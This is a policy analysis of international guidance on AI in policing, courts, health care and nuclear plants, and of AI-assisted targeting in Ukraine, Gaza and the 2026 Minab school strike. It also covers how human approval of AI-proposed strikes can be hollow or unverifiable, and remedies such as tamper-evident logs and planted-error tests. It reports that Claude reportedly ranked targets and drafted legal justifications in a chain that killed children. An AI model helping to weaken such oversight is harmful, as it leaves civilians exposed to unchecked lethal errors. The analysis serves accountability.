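INTERPOL, the police cooperation organisation, and UNICRI, a UN institute that studies crime and justice, wrote a *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*, which they revised in 2024. It covers police use of AI in general, including evidence analysis and facial recognition. Its principles include lawfulness, fairness and minimising harm. It also gives police forces a plan for adopting AI and two questionnaires, one on the force's readiness and one on the risks of a particular system.

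The questionnaires make the principles more practical, but each police force fills them in itself and can keep the answers secret. A police chief who wants a new system could score it generously without anyone outside the force knowing. The process is very similar to the Global Commission's self-assessment for armed forces, except that it lacks peer review.

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, published guidelines for the use of AI in courts in December 2025. They contain fifteen principles, such as transparency, accountability and human oversight, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). They address court systems and individual judges, and cover uses from managing cases to supporting a judge's decision.

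Courts began using AI well before they had guidance on it. A draft of UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 44% of people working in the justice system already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had provided guidelines or training. At least 35% of those surveyed were therefore using AI without either.

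Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI tools in Argentina increased case processing by nearly 300%. That figure measures speed and doesn't show whether the decisions were right. The report also mentions misuse in the High Court in London, where lawyers cited cases that didn't exist.

The London case also shows why courts are a fairly safe place for voluntary guidance. The other side in a lawsuit has good reason to check the citations, judges can punish lawyers who invent them, and a higher court can overturn a bad judgment. People in a house that a military officer is about to strike can't challenge the evidence against them. Police software falls in between. A defendant can challenge a false match at trial if the prosecution discloses that it used the software, but someone whom the police stop and release may never learn why.

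### Hospitals and clinics

The World Health Organization (WHO) has written three main texts on AI. In 2021 it published six ethical principles, including protecting people's autonomy and making clear who is responsible. In 2023 it advised regulators on topics such as documentation, clinical testing and data quality. Its newest guidance, published in January 2024 and reissued in 2025, covers large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text.

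The newest text makes more specific demands than most of the guidance on military AI. It says governments should assign an agency to assess and approve such models for use in health care. When a model is deployed on a large scale, independent auditors should examine its effects and publish the results separately for groups such as older or disabled patients. A hospital could then learn that a model works well on average but badly for some of its patients. Armed forces could publish similar audits after a conflict without revealing how their software recognises targets.

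WHO can't compel any government to do this, and progress seems slow. In November 2025, its European office published a survey of 50 of the region's 53 countries. Only four had a national strategy for AI in health, though many more were already using AI to help with diagnosis.

Medical device law covers some uses of AI in medicine. In the EU and the United States, a company generally needs approval or certification before it can sell a program to detect tumours. But whether the law applies depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. If a doctor asks a general chatbot about a scan, the chatbot may never have been tested for that purpose.

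The Global Commission gave military medicine a lower priority because hospitals use similar software. This reasoning is sound when an army buys the same tumour detector as a civilian hospital, because a regulator has probably examined the product under device law. It is much weaker when an army commissions its own software to decide which wounded soldiers to treat first, because the AI Act's exclusion applies and the software may not go through civilian checks.

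### UNESCO's measure of readiness

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, is the widest agreement on AI ethics so far, though it isn't binding. It sets out values and principles and gives policy advice based on them in eleven areas, including data, health and education. Unlike the AI Act, it has no general exclusion for defence, and it includes the rule that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The Global Commission borrowed from it for military AI.

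The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

Unlike the sponsors of the military declarations, UNESCO has built a tool to assess how far each country is from carrying out the text. Its readiness assessment covers five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. A national team answers the questions with UNESCO's help, using figures and interviews, and the result is a report with recommendations. For example, the report might show that a country has a data protection law but nobody with the skills to enforce it.

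By 2024 UNESCO was working on the assessment with more than 50 countries. That figure includes countries that had only started, so fewer had completed one. UNESCO publishes the finished reports country by country, so outsiders can count them and read their findings.

The assessment is still limited evidence of adoption. Governments volunteer for it, so the sample probably overrepresents those that take the subject seriously. It measures whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to follow the Recommendation, which corresponds mostly to published policy, the second of the five levels of adoption. It doesn't measure whether a particular hospital or police force behaves any differently. A country can also complete the assessment and score badly, so completing it doesn't show that the country complies.

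A military version would be easy to design. Its questions could cover whether a ministry has named a responsible officer, trains the users of its software and reviews the legality of updates. A government could publish the answers without revealing how any weapon works.

### What a civilian regulator can do

Nearly all the international guidance for these civilian settings is voluntary, like the military declarations, but national or EU authorities with legal powers often back the civilian guidance.

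| Setting | Newest international guidance | Who can stop or punish misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | IAEA report, 2025 | The national regulator, through the plant's licence |
| Industrial control | Guide by nine cyber agencies, 2025 | An industry regulator, if there is one |
| Police | INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit, 2024 | Courts and data protection authorities |
| Courts | UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Higher courts |
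| Health care | WHO guidance on multimodal models, 2025 | Medical device regulators |
| Armed forces | REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Mainly the ministry itself, and courts afterwards |

The power to license is the most useful of these, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. A nuclear operator can't use the software until it shows the regulator that it controls the risks. In a defence ministry, by contrast, the officials who test a tool and review its legality work for the same minister as the officials who want it.

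Inspection matters because paperwork can be wrong. A nuclear inspector, for example, can visit the control room and ask an operator what she would do if the AI failed. Fines are the least promising civilian regulatory power to copy for military AI, since a fine on an army would mostly move money from one part of the government to another.

Secrecy, the usual reason for keeping outsiders away from military systems, is a good reason not to publish targeting data but a weaker one for having no outside inspector. Britain's civilian nuclear regulator already licenses and inspects the sites where AWE makes the country's nuclear warheads. It has no say over the design of the weapons, but its security-cleared inspectors check that the work is safe for staff and neighbours. A government could give a similar body the right to see the test results and logs of targeting software.

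## Whether the guidance changes conduct in war

Armed forces in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have used AI without any such inspector. The public has learned about this use mostly from journalists, companies and anonymous officers, and for one strike in Iran also from UN investigators.

### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason for drone autonomy in Ukraine. With many newer attack drones, the pilot marks a target on the video and software flies the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot chooses the target, so such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon, but the pilot can't call it back once the link is lost.

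The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner and comes mainly from interested parties. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had made a small number of attacks without an operator, a claim that also promotes its product. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. A fast processor found in a wreck is evidence of what a drone could do, but not of whether a person chose the target of a particular attack. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn referred to growing reports that armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons, but the statement includes no specific cases.

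Neither army publishes how often its drones attack without a person choosing the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical next step, so his government was unlikely to be holding back on principle. Poor performance may be a stronger restraint. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds partly autonomous drones, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of all targets because they are camouflaged. If that is typical, armies have a practical reason to keep human pilots, regardless of the guidance.

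### Target lists in Gaza

The dispute over Gaza is about software that proposes targets. The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses one such system, the Gospel, which recommends targets to an analyst. In November 2023 the army said it aimed for the system's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking whether the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

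One person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts if each name took 20 seconds, or about 770 shifts if each took ten minutes.

The army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what the software does and how carefully people checked it, but in both a person approved the target. The six officers' testimony is valuable because they described their own work, but they were anonymous and can't speak for the whole army. Nobody outside the army has established how long a typical review took or how many people died because of a wrong entry.

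### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes and recorded a remark in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database. The outdated entry then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, and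 the site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials blame people for the error. Analysts had missed the new walls and the school's public listings, which software might well have caught. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that identifying such problems is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence of a software fault. The officials' two accounts are compatible, since some people made the error and others assumed the software would catch it. Students in the flight-simulator experiment made a similar mistake when they missed events that their automated aid had failed to report.

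Speed probably made this worse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. These totals don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had prepared targets beforehand and many people worked in parallel. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed that one person had handled about 2,000 targets in two weeks, twice as many as 50 to 100 people had handled in six months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With 40-hour weeks, that is 2.4 minutes per target. The total time per target may have been longer, because Sankar was promoting his product and lawyers and commanders are supposed to review targets after the planners.

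A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction needs. The State Department gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and American officials say their forces do not target civilians.

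It remains unclear how carefully anyone looked at the target in the last two days. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally have checked it then, but the sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for a closer comparison of satellite images. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but that doesn't tell us how carefully the target was checked. According to Military Times, Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, a lawyer who read a fluent draft would still have had to find out whether the building was a school.

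One strike can't show whether Maven raises or lowers civilian deaths overall. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the program's early use in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. But the first Trump administration loosened the rules for US strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, so the rise may have had little to do with Maven.

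### Minab and the requests in the guidance

The evidence from Minab is detailed enough to compare with what the REAIM texts and the Global Commission ask for.

| Request | What sources report about Minab | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Train users in a system's limits | Some staff expected a check that Maven did not make | What their training had covered |
| Check other intelligence | The 2019 remark was in a separate tool | Whether anyone examined a recent image |
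| Assess humanitarian risks | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Whether a specialist would have noticed the school |
| Keep audit trails | Investigators could trace the analyst's remark and the later reviews | Whether logs show what each reviewer saw, and for how long |
| Report incidents and learn from them | An inquiry began in March and went to Central Command in April; Palantir added a check for inconsistent intelligence | The inquiry's findings, still unpublished in late October |

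The third row resulted from cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reduced these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%. The commanders also chose not to involve the team in planning. The cuts left fewer people to question targets at a time when the software made it possible to propose more of them.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If a headquarters measures success by speed and scale, every extra check appears to reduce it. The guidance calls for these checks but not for a different measure of success.

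### Why a human's approval is hard to verify

Inspectors trying to confirm an army's promise that a person approves every attack would face the same difficulty as those verifying a treaty on autonomous weapons. They can learn little from a drone's appearance, and an update may change the software the day after they test it. The army will also be reluctant to show them its logs, since these could reveal its sources and how the software recognises a target. GC REAIM points out that secrecy makes an enemy's systems harder to assess, but also makes the assessment more valuable.

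Even a genuine record of human approval may be weak evidence that the review catches errors. In a hypothetical example, 10% of a program's proposed strikes are wrong and an officer rejects 0.5% of all proposals. Even if every rejection is correct, she catches only one error in 20, yet the army could truthfully report that a human had approved every strike. An inspector would therefore need the rejection rate, an independent estimate of the error rate, and the time spent on each proposal.

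Tamper-evident logs would help against an army that edits its records after a bad strike. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 3 = H(entry 3, fingerprint 2)

H is a standard function whose output changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the input. A change to entry 1 would therefore change every later fingerprint. If the army deposited the latest fingerprint with an outside body every evening, an investigator who later gained access to the log could trust that nobody had altered the entries since they were fingerprinted and deposited. The deposit would reveal nothing about the entries themselves. The log could show how long an approval screen was open, but not whether the officer was reading it. It also could not expose a strike that nobody logged, and at Minab it would have preserved the false entry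 that the school was a military site.

Inspecting procedures is less technical and might have helped more. An inspector at Central Command in early 2026 could have found one person doing the work of ten, and two intelligence tools with no link between them. She could also have run an exercise with planted errors. But people behave differently when an inspector is watching, and a drill with 50 targets doesn't reproduce the conditions of a day with 1,000 targets.

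Shared test standards would make accuracy claims comparable. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure means little without knowing which objects were tested and in what conditions. If allies used the same images and definition of an error, a buyer could tell which of two programs was better at finding tanks under camouflage. The result would apply only to the version tested. Such a test would also have missed the problem at Minab, where the program could have recognised every building perfectly and still used an outdated label.

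Of these remedies, only after-action disclosure would let the public learn what happened in a particular attack. The Pentagon can disclose quickly. In 2021 it admitted within three weeks that a drone strike in Kabul had killed civilians by mistake, after journalists had investigated it. In the Minab case, Central Command's head promised Congress transparency in May, but Donald Trump said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. An army that decides case by case what to disclose can delay reports of its failures while publishing its successes. A fixed deadline for publishing a redacted summary of every strike that kills more than a set number of civilians would prevent this, but it would still depend on the army admitting that the strike was its own. Central Command denies responsibility for a second attack on the day of the Minab attack, in Lamerd, where the UN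 mission says American missiles killed 22 civilians.

### Agreements about incidents

Rivals who can't inspect each other's software may still be able to agree on what to do when something goes wrong. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of accidents between their ships and aircraft. It set rules that included a ban on mock attacks with aimed guns, and the two navies met every year to go over complaints. GC REAIM credits the agreement with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes, and attributes this to its narrow focus on one route to a war that neither side wanted. Improving relations in 1972 probably also explain part of the effect. The agreement didn't stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

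The navies could see violations. A captain can tell when another ship has aimed its guns at his, and can report that ship's name and the time, but he can't tell why an uncrewed boat has turned towards him.

GC REAIM nevertheless wants states to negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement, which would include some transparency about military AI in peacetime. It also wants all states to agree that their systems should behave in stable and predictable ways. These proposals are much broader than the 1972 rules and would require states to disclose what they most want to hide. A narrower agreement could regulate behaviour that others can observe. For example, it could require uncrewed craft to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, whether a person or software is steering them. States could then detect a breach without inspecting the software. Such a rule would do little about targeting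 programs, because their mistakes look like any other strike to outside observers.

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. In a speech on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun but the two governments were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also describes the channel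 as a plan.

The planned US-China AI incident channel may deal more with companies' models than with military weapons. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. That would be the channel's most valuable use, since a prompt call might persuade the other side that an intrusion was an accident. But the other side would have to answer the call and believe the caller. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister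 declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Two readings of the record

On an optimistic reading, norms work slowly, through training, procurement and reputation. After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and within a few years planners were routinely asking them to review targets, although no rule required it. Reputation may also have mattered after Minab. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target, which suggests they now expect such a check. Palantir then added software that looks for inconsistent intelligence. The company had commercial reasons to do so, but norms are supposed to influence procurement through such incentives.

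The cynical reading is that states endorse guidance that doesn't require them to give anything up. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration under which states should train staff and make systems auditable, and three years later it fought a war in which its staff misunderstood what their main targeting program checked. The practice of consulting civilian-harm specialists ended once a minister considered it an obstacle. Armies insist that humans make the decisions, which is easy to say when nobody can measure how carefully they make them.

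Minab is weaker evidence for the cynical reading than it first seems. The civilian-harm teams came from an older American policy, so their growth and decline are weak evidence of what declarations on AI do. The Biden administration published the 2023 declaration, and its successor has refused to endorse the latest REAIM text. A fairer test would look at governments that still support the guidance, but no documented case involves such a government using targeting software on this scale. Ukraine, which endorsed the 2026 Pathways, comes closest, but the limits of the technology could explain the pilots' role there as well as any norm could.

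Governments' insistence that humans decide doesn't show whether the guidance changes conduct, since a government might say it out of conviction or because nobody can check. It would be stronger evidence if a ministry accepted a disadvantage to follow the guidance, for example by withdrawing a useful program in wartime because it had failed a test. Britain's directive requires withdrawal in such cases, so a published count of withdrawals would help answer the question. Safeguards that survived a change of government would also suggest that the guidance changes conduct.

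Planted errors could provide a more systematic test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers in states that endorsed the Pathways caught 60% of planted errors beforehand and 75% three years later, while officers in similar states that did not endorse it went from 50% to 62%. The endorsing states improved by 15 points, but better software and more experience might have produced 12 of those anyway, leaving 3 that the text might explain. Comparing only the final rates, 75% and 62%, would attribute 13 points to the text. Even the 3 points could have another cause, since governments that endorse such texts may already plan to spend more on training.

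No armed force publishes such figures. The Minab inquiry may already have established whether the people who approved the school as a target had been taught what Maven doesn't check. If the Pentagon published that part of the inquiry, it would show whether the training failed or never took place.
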